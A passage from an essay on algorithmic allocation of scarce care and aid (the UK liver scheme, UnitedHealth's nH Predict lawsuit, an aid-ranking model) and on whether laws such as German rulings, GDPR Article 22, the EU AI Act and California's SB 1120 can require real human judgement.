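During roughly the first three years of the scheme, patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through the score. They were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. In an earlier letter in The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by running simulated patients through the formula. When they added cancer to a patient with liver disease, the chance of an offer fell, because the model predicted that cancer would help the patient to survive without a transplant. They put the relative effect at 2.08 for a small tumour and 1.49 for a large one.

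The past records may explain this absurd result. Cancer patients in them had much healthier livers than other patients. Bilirubin builds up in the blood as the liver fails, and their median level was 21, compared with 57 for the others. A model could easily have learned to associate cancer with longer survival. The service updated its estimates in October 2022 using a larger set of patients, but in April 2025 the patient groups were still asking whether the changes had worked for people with cancer.

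### Fewer deaths, but longer waits

The main defence of the scheme is that fewer people die while they wait, which the patient groups accept. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) reports that 2,808 adults joined the list for a non-emergency transplant between March 2014 and March 2017. Within a year of joining, 307 of them (10.9%) had died or come off the list because their condition had worsened. Of the 5,770 who joined in the scheme's first six years, 495 (8.6%) had. At the old rate, about 136 more of them would have died or come off the list.

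The comparison cannot show how much of this improvement came from the score, because the pandemic and new machines for preserving livers also affected transplants in those years. Some patients are also waiting longer. Among those who joined in 2016/17, 71% had a transplant within a year, compared with 61% of those who joined in 2023/24. The rate of deaths and removals is still lower at two years, having fallen from 12.9% to 10.9%.

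Total deaths can fall while patients like Carla wait longer, so a lower total does not show that the scheme is fair to her. But anyone who wants to move her up the list has to accept that some patients like David may die as a result.

The death rate also leaves out what waiting is like. One patient who waited more than three years told the patient groups, "I wasn't living; I was existing." Another itched so constantly that they could hardly sleep. Conditions like this can ruin someone's life without making death likely within five years, so a score based on survival gives them little weight.

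The scheme deals with some of these patients separately, as "variant syndromes". It uses a lottery to give them about 10% of the livers that reach this stage, and the rest go to patients with chronic liver disease or cancer. This protects patients whom the score would nearly always rank last, but somebody still had to choose 10% rather than 5% or 20%.

Patients with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, are often diagnosed before 40. In September 2025 their charity, PSC Support, responded to the draft report of an official review of the scheme. Its *NLOS* backed recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, include quality of life in a score based on need, and let patients appeal against their priority. It also backed a tool that would let patients and others calculate a score.

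The committee had finished its review by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of putting it into practice. Rowe, a critic of the old score, had co-written the Lancet letter. The scheme entered 2026 awaiting a redesign.

### Refused rehabilitation at UnitedHealth

A liver that Carla doesn't get goes to another patient, but an insurer that refuses to pay for care keeps the money, at least at first. Unnecessary treatment raises costs for the insurer's other members, so limiting care can also serve solidarity. Still, its members have more reason to ask who benefits from the limit.

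UnitedHealth is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded health plans that private insurers run for older Americans. It uses software called nH Predict to estimate how long patients will need care after they leave hospital. In November 2023 the families of two members who had died sued the company, alleging that it used these estimates to override doctors and wrongly refuse payment. According to Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the plaintiffs say they had to spend up to $70,000 of their own money on continuing care.

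The news site STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats this claim and the insurer's answer that it uses the tool only as a guide. If the goal applied to each patient, a stay predicted to last 14 days could vary by little more than three hours. Staff could meet such a target only by ignoring most of the differences between patients. The complaint also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the predictions.

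The courts have not yet decided whether these allegations are true. On 13 February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. These claims concern whether the company met its contractual obligations, according to the Becker's article *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The plaintiffs might therefore win without the court deciding how accurate nH Predict is or what UnitedHealth's members owe each other.

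On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the judge granted at least part of the plaintiffs' request in six of seven categories. The documents include records on whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's case page, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

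The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set new deadlines in May for the plaintiffs' attempt to represent other members in a class action. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the "filed-rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs argued in their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the request came more than a year too late.

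Insurers can refuse claims in bulk without a sophisticated prediction. ProPublica reported in 2023 that another insurer, Cigna, used a system to compare diagnoses with a list of tests and procedures it would pay for. Doctors then refused the mismatched claims in batches, more than 300,000 of them over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, low-cost services, and that it does not deny anyone care because the review happens after treatment. Refusing payment after treatment is different from stopping rehabilitation on day 15, but a patient who receives an unexpected bill may hesitate to have the next test.

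### A queue for humanitarian aid

Aid agencies have to turn away more people as their budgets shrink. In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) cites figures showing that humanitarian aid from the main donor countries fell by 35.8% in 2025. For 2026, the United Nations counted 239 million people in need and planned to reach 135 million of them. Nowak argues that nobody can set priorities on this scale by hand, and proposes software that may build a queue for humans to review but may not reject anyone on its own.

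The model scores households on seven ethical criteria. It learns the weight of each criterion from a survey in six languages, in which people choose who should get scarce aid. Nowak worries that averaging everyone's answers could produce a rule that no culture holds. The model therefore has eight sets of weights and mixes them according to information about the respondent. An aid worker can read the weights, change them and overrule the ranking.

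Nowak has so far tested the model only on an invented population. He gave it hidden moral preferences, generated 104 million responses from them, and checked whether the model could recover them. It passed all 16 checks he had set in advance, though he reports that two of them tested less than their titles suggest. This is a sensible way to find faults in a program before using it on real people, whose true preferences nobody can look up. But it can't show that real people have preferences of this kind. Only 12 people had tried the survey, and Nowak treated their answers as internal testing.

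The rule against rejection is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose 5,000 families apply and the agency can help 2,000. The family in place 3,400 gets nothing, although neither the software nor an aid worker has rejected it. A reviewer who starts at the top of the queue will run out of money before she reaches its file. She can correct the order only if she also looks at files near the bottom.

Errors in earlier aid programmes suggest that many files there would be worth reviewing. In Togo, a programme that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households missed 53% of eligible households in its rural evaluation. A conventional survey of household circumstances would have missed about 37%, but Togo lacked the household register needed for one. Older methods are often no better, since all of 42 programmes in 25 countries missed at least 44%.

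An agency could strengthen Nowak's rule by having staff examine a random sample of families below the cut-off. It could also reserve part of its budget for families that reviewers think the ranking has missed, much as the liver scheme reserves a share for patients its score does not suit. Both measures would take money or staff time away from families near the top, and the agency would have to justify that. But without some such measure, the ban on rejection protects few of the families who need it.

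### How a formula can serve solidarity

People often feel more sympathy for those who are close to them or resemble them. Nowak cites a meta-analysis that found a modest tendency to favour one's own group. A public health service or an aid agency has to help strangers too, and a formula can give a patient who lives far from a transplant centre the same priority as one the surgeon knows. NHS Blood and Transplant requires every centre to use the same criteria "in the interests of equity and justice". Solidarity partly requires treating members alike, so using a formula does not necessarily mean replacing solidarity with something colder.

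A formula can also make unfairness easier to find. Attia and colleagues could add cancer to a simulated patient and see how the score changed. Under the old system, they would have had to ask doctors at every centre about the same invented patients, and the doctors' answers might not have matched their actual decisions. Once the service agrees on a correction, it can apply it at every centre. In May 2023, for example, it set the weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, although the statisticians had found that this factor helped to predict survival. But an error in the formula also affects patients at every centre, not just those of one doctor.

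These advantages depend on whether outsiders can examine the formula. Attia and colleagues were able to examine the liver score, but it uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. Patient groups say the weight of each is unclear and warn that this could reduce public confidence in organ donation. A court had to order UnitedHealth to hand over records about nH Predict. Nowak is withholding the names and weights of his seven criteria until August 2030 so that future respondents don't learn how the survey scores their answers. That is reasonable for an experiment, but no agency should use the model to distribute aid while families cannot find out how it measures need.

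Discretion can also help people whom a formula serves badly. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, which account for about a quarter of liver transplants since 2018, still go to regional centres, which can give them to any of their patients. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some patients and wants it to continue until a new scheme has proved fair. The regional choice that the score largely replaced now makes up for some of the score's faults, but only for patients whose doctors use it that way.

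Maximising benefit could also lead a service to judge its members' conduct. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* considers whether predictions of patients' behaviour should affect who gets a liver. If a model predicted that David would start drinking again, moving him down the list might save more years of life. It would also make help conditional on a forecast of his behaviour, which he could not disprove before the liver went to someone else. The group would have to decide whether to accept that condition.

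An appeals process helps when someone has entered the wrong blood test or missed an unusual fact, such as Ana's earlier donation. It would not help Carla if her data were correct and the computer applied the formula properly. Her complaint is about the five-year limit, so she needs a say in what the formula should be. British liver patients have some influence, through consultations and the charities that represent them. UnitedHealth's members can complain, sue or choose another insurer, though someone who needs rehabilitation this week can't wait for a court. Families who depend on aid have the least influence, because they don't fund the agency or elect the governments that fund it.

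## Whether law can require human judgement

Patients who cannot change the formula that allocates livers or question an insurer's software may turn to the law. Legislators and courts have tried to protect them by limiting what a decision-maker may weigh, for example by forbidding a hospital to count a patient's age, or by requiring that a person make the decision. A court can often enforce a limit by reading the rule or testing the software. But to enforce a requirement for human judgement, it needs evidence of what the person was thinking.

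### Passengers on a hijacked airliner

In 2005 Germany's parliament passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the circumstances showed that the hijackers meant to kill people with it and that nothing else could stop them. Parliament was responding to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in January 2003, when a man circled Frankfurt's banking district in a small plane and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

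1. The constitution forbids the state to treat a person as a mere object of its actions.
2. The passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless and have no influence over what the hijackers or the air force do.
3. If the state shoots the plane down, it kills these people as a means of saving others, and so treats them as objects.
4. Parliament therefore may not authorise the shooting, however many people it would save.

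The judges rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, because a person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live, and nobody on the ground can be certain that the passengers will die. An association of pilots told the court that hijackers' aims usually remain a matter of speculation until the end, because an interceptor's crew can learn little about what is happening on board. The man over Frankfurt turned out to be confused, and he landed once he got the telephone call he had demanded. The judges also called it "an entirely preposterous fiction" that people consent to such a death when they board a plane. The state must protect people on the ground too, but only by means the constitution allows.

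The same court found no breach of dignity in shooting down an unmanned aircraft, or one carrying only attackers. It reasoned that attackers are responsible for the events they started and can turn the plane round.

In the terms used for the ammunition depot, the court held that parliament may not set any *k* for innocent passengers, however high. The third step of its argument is open to dispute, because shooting down the plane would save the people below even if every passenger survived. The passengers' deaths therefore look more like a side effect, as the deaths of the depot's neighbours do, and the law of war permits such deaths if they are not excessive. The judges could answer that the state still decides alone whether defenceless people live. They also limited their reasoning to armed force used outside a state of war.

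The ruling does not require human judgement, although opponents of autonomous weapons may like its language. The 2005 law already reserved the decision for a minister, and the court still struck it down. The court's objection would apply equally to a decision made by a machine and one made by a person, however thoughtful. Its reasoning also offers little protection to enemy soldiers, who resemble the attackers more than the passengers. The judges left open how criminal law would treat a minister who gave the order anyway. He would have to act without permission and defend himself afterwards.

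### Accidents that a car cannot avoid

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an Ethics Commission of fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates to consider self-driving cars. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), concluded that the decision in a true dilemma, such as a choice between one life and another, depends on the particular situation and on how people in it behave. The commission therefore held that nobody can standardise such decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. It also prohibited distinguishing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

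Christoph Lütge, one of its members, said in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by his university, TUM, that this prohibition is based on human dignity. A car may not follow a rule to hit the older person when in doubt, which is the kind of rule that visitors to the Moral Machine preferred.

Like the court, the commission distinguished between permitting an act beforehand and judging it afterwards. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may find that he was not to blame. That finding takes account of his particular circumstances, and the commission did not think engineers could turn it into a general instruction.

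But a car whose makers refuse to program a choice will still do something. If it brakes and stays in its lane, it will hit whoever is there. The commission accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, although it prohibited offsetting victims against one another. It reconciled these positions by considering the risk before anyone knows who will be hurt. If the software lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the person the car later hits.

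A supporter of the 2005 law could say something similar about air travel, since each passenger is also safer in a country where hijackers cannot destroy a city. The difference is that the minister would already know which plane he was about to destroy, while a programmer, much like the hospital board when it sets *w*, does not know who will be affected.

### The triage law and why the court annulled it

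In December 2021, Germany's constitutional court ruled on a complaint by people with severe disabilities, who feared that hospitals short of intensive care would put them last. The court found that parliament had breached the constitution by doing nothing to prevent this (press release, *The legislator must take effective measures*, 2021). Parliament responded in December 2022 with a rule for shortages caused at least partly by an infectious disease.

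Under the rule described in the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the patients independently and agree, and the hospital had to document the procedure. If the two doctors disagreed, a third joined them and the majority decided, according to Alpmann Schmidt's *Triage-Regelungen verfassungswidrig* (2026), a case note for law students.

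Suppose two patients need the only free ventilator. Greta is 78 and has a 70% chance of surviving her illness with it. Jonas is 40 and has a 60% chance. The law would have required the hospital to give it to Greta, although Jonas might gain 30 more years of life. The hospital could not have used *w* or expected years of life in its decision.

With a single criterion, an inspector can easily see if a doctor has written "younger patient" in the record, but it is harder to see what went into the 70%. A doctor who thinks life with a disability is worth less may unknowingly estimate a disabled patient's chances at 50% when the evidence supports 65%. A second doctor helps only if she does not share the prejudice. Critics tested the liver score with invented patients, but inspectors cannot test a doctor's private estimate that way.

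The law also forbade doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. If Jonas had arrived an hour before Greta, he would have kept the ventilator. In a pandemic patients arrive one by one, so the order of arrival might often have mattered more than the criterion.

Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void in an order of 23 September 2025. The official announcement, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), mentions only the constitutional freedom of occupation, so a reader could easily conclude that parliaments may not tell doctors whom to treat.

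The court held, much more narrowly, that the law interfered with doctors' freedom to treat patients by their own professional judgement. A valid law can limit that freedom, but this one was invalid because the federal parliament had no power to pass it. Alpmann Schmidt explains that the federation may legislate for measures "against" infectious diseases, which means measures that contain or prevent them. A rule for sharing out ventilators deals with the consequences of a pandemic and does nothing to stop infections. The court never examined whether the criterion itself was constitutional. It also rejected the doctors' claim about freedom of conscience, because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions. Two of the eight judges dissented from the annulment.

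In 2006 the court also found that the federation lacked the necessary power, but it still ruled on the substance. The 2025 order did not, so it leaves the first legal method intact. Germany's 16 states may pass similar rules, and the duty to protect disabled patients remains. Verfassungsblog's *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025) criticises the court for first blaming the legislature for inaction and then telling it that it had no power to legislate on the matter. A position paper by Behindertenbeauftragter Bayern (2025) calls on the states to adopt uniform rules quickly.

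### A credit score that settles the outcome

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known example of the second method. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

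The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), dealt with a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It said that its customers, not SCHUFA, make the decisions.

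In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German court that referred the case had found that a poor credit score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that producing a score is already an automated decision when the score plays such a "determining role". Otherwise, the scoring company could say that it had made no decision, while the bank could not explain a formula it had never seen. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

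Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that a factual finding about the banks turns the score into a decision. The choice of statistic therefore matters. As JD Supra notes, lenders sometimes refuse people with good scores too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have poor scores, and the bank refuses 196 of them along with 240 of the 800 who have good scores. The bank has departed from the score in 244 cases, almost a quarter, which looks like independent judgement. Yet an applicant with a poor score has only a 2% chance of a loan. A court that wants to protect her should look at how often the bank refuses applicants with poor scores, rather than how often it departs from the score across all applicants.

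The reasoning could extend to health care. If a European insurer bought recovery forecasts and almost always stopped paying for rehabilitation when the forecast recommended stopping, the forecast would probably count as the decision, even if a person signed the letter. Article 22 also puts stricter conditions on automated decisions that use health data. But a country could pass a law authorising automatic kidney allocation with suitable safeguards, so the article does not guarantee that a human would decide Boris's case.

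The CJEU did not say how often a bank must depart from poor scores before the score stops being decisive. Even a fixed rate would not settle whether a person is exercising judgement, because a careful doctor will almost always agree with a very accurate forecast.

### Oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act approaches the same problem through the design of the system. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include software that triages emergency patients and software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to health services. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

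- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

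A regulator can check much of this by reading the manual, trying the override, and asking for training records. These checks are useful because a doctor who cannot reverse a ranking has no chance to judge it. But nearly everything on the list is an ability, which people may have without using. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since trained pilots and radiologists have often deferred to faulty advice.

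The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so its rule on automation bias could not have applied to Patriot and does not cover a European army's targeting software. The rule does not yet protect patients either, because the duties for high-risk systems, originally due from August 2026, have been postponed by an amending law. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency triage and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

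### California's rule on medical necessity

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, comes closest to requiring judgement outright. Health insurers may not let software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

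The law also bars insurers' tools from basing a determination solely on data about a group. An insurer could not stop paying for a stroke patient's care on day 15 just because a tool forecast that similar patients usually go home after 14 days. The law requires human judgement where a mistake would hurt the patient, but software may still approve care by itself.

Regulators can inspect the software and confirm that a physician has a licence and opened the file. It is harder to confirm that she "considered" it, because a doctor who glances at the history and accepts the recommendation has also opened everything the law lists.

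### What an inspector could check

Suppose an insurer's software recommends that payment for a patient's rehabilitation stop on day 15, and a doctor has to approve. A year later, an inspector can look for five kinds of evidence that the doctor exercised judgement, but the doctor could supply all five without having done so.

| Evidence | Where the law uses something like it | How the doctor could supply it without judging |
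|---|---|---|
| A signature | SB 1120 and the German triage law | She signs 200 refusals together at the end of the day |
| Time spent | None of these laws sets a minimum | She leaves each file open for ten minutes while she answers email |
| Power to overrule | Article 14 | The software has an override button that she never thinks of using |
| Rate of disagreement | The SCHUFA judgment | She reverses every tenth refusal, whoever the patient is |
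| Reasons | The triage law's duty to document | A language model writes a paragraph from the patient's record and she approves it |

The evidence can still be useful. An insurer pretends to review cases mainly because real review costs money. If it already has to pay a doctor for ten minutes on each file, it saves very little by having her ignore the file. Several requirements together can therefore make pretence pointless, though each is easy to satisfy alone. They would not stop a doctor from reading everything and still deferring to the software out of habit.

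The order of events is harder to fake than the time spent, which is another reason to have the doctor record her own view before she sees the software's. The triage law's independent examinations worked on a similar principle. If two doctors examine Greta separately, their estimates will sometimes differ, so if a year of records shows the same percentage from both doctors every time, one of them is probably copying.

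An inspector could also choose a few refusals at random and ask the doctor why, for example, it did not matter that the patient lives alone on the third floor, or what would have changed her mind. A doctor who considered the case can usually answer, while one who merely signed will have to work out an answer on the spot. The inspector would have to ask within days, because memory fades. Planted errors would show only whether the doctor notices mistakes of fact.

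### How courts already test deliberation

Defenders of these laws can fairly reply that courts have never been able to observe how a person reaches a decision. A judge, minister or licensing official could toss a coin and tell no one. The law addresses this by requiring them to hear both sides and give reasons, and by allowing others to review the result. A court may overturn a decision if the reasons omit an important fact, rely on a forbidden one, or repeat a policy without considering whether the case is an exception. If this indirect evidence is good enough when officials decide alone, it is hard to see why it should be useless when software has advised them.

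The US Supreme Court faced the problem in the 1930s, when livestock traders complained that the agriculture secretary had fixed their fees without considering the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), it declared that "the one who decides must hear". But when the dispute returned in 1941, the court disapproved of lawyers' questioning of the secretary about how much of the record he had studied. It would not examine an official's mental processes any more than a judge's. The law therefore required him to consider the evidence but made it hard to prove that he had not.

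This reply is convincing about the general method, but language models have weakened its best piece of evidence. Writing a page of specific reasons used to require studying the case, so the page was some proof of study. Software can now produce that page for any outcome in seconds. Written reasons still let a patient find errors and appeal, but they are much weaker evidence that the doctor deliberated unless she can also explain and defend them in person.

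Someone also has to ask for the reasons to be reviewed. OQ could complain to a regulator and then go to court, and a patient in California can ask independent doctors to review a refusal. The family next to the ammunition depot will not see the officer's reasons, and an army has grounds to keep them secret while the fighting lasts. He may write on his form that the attack would destroy 540 rockets, that four deaths are expected and that these are not excessive. If the same sentence appears on every form that week with only the numbers changed, an investigator inside the army could notice and ask him about it. No European data-protection or AI regulator would have the power to question him.
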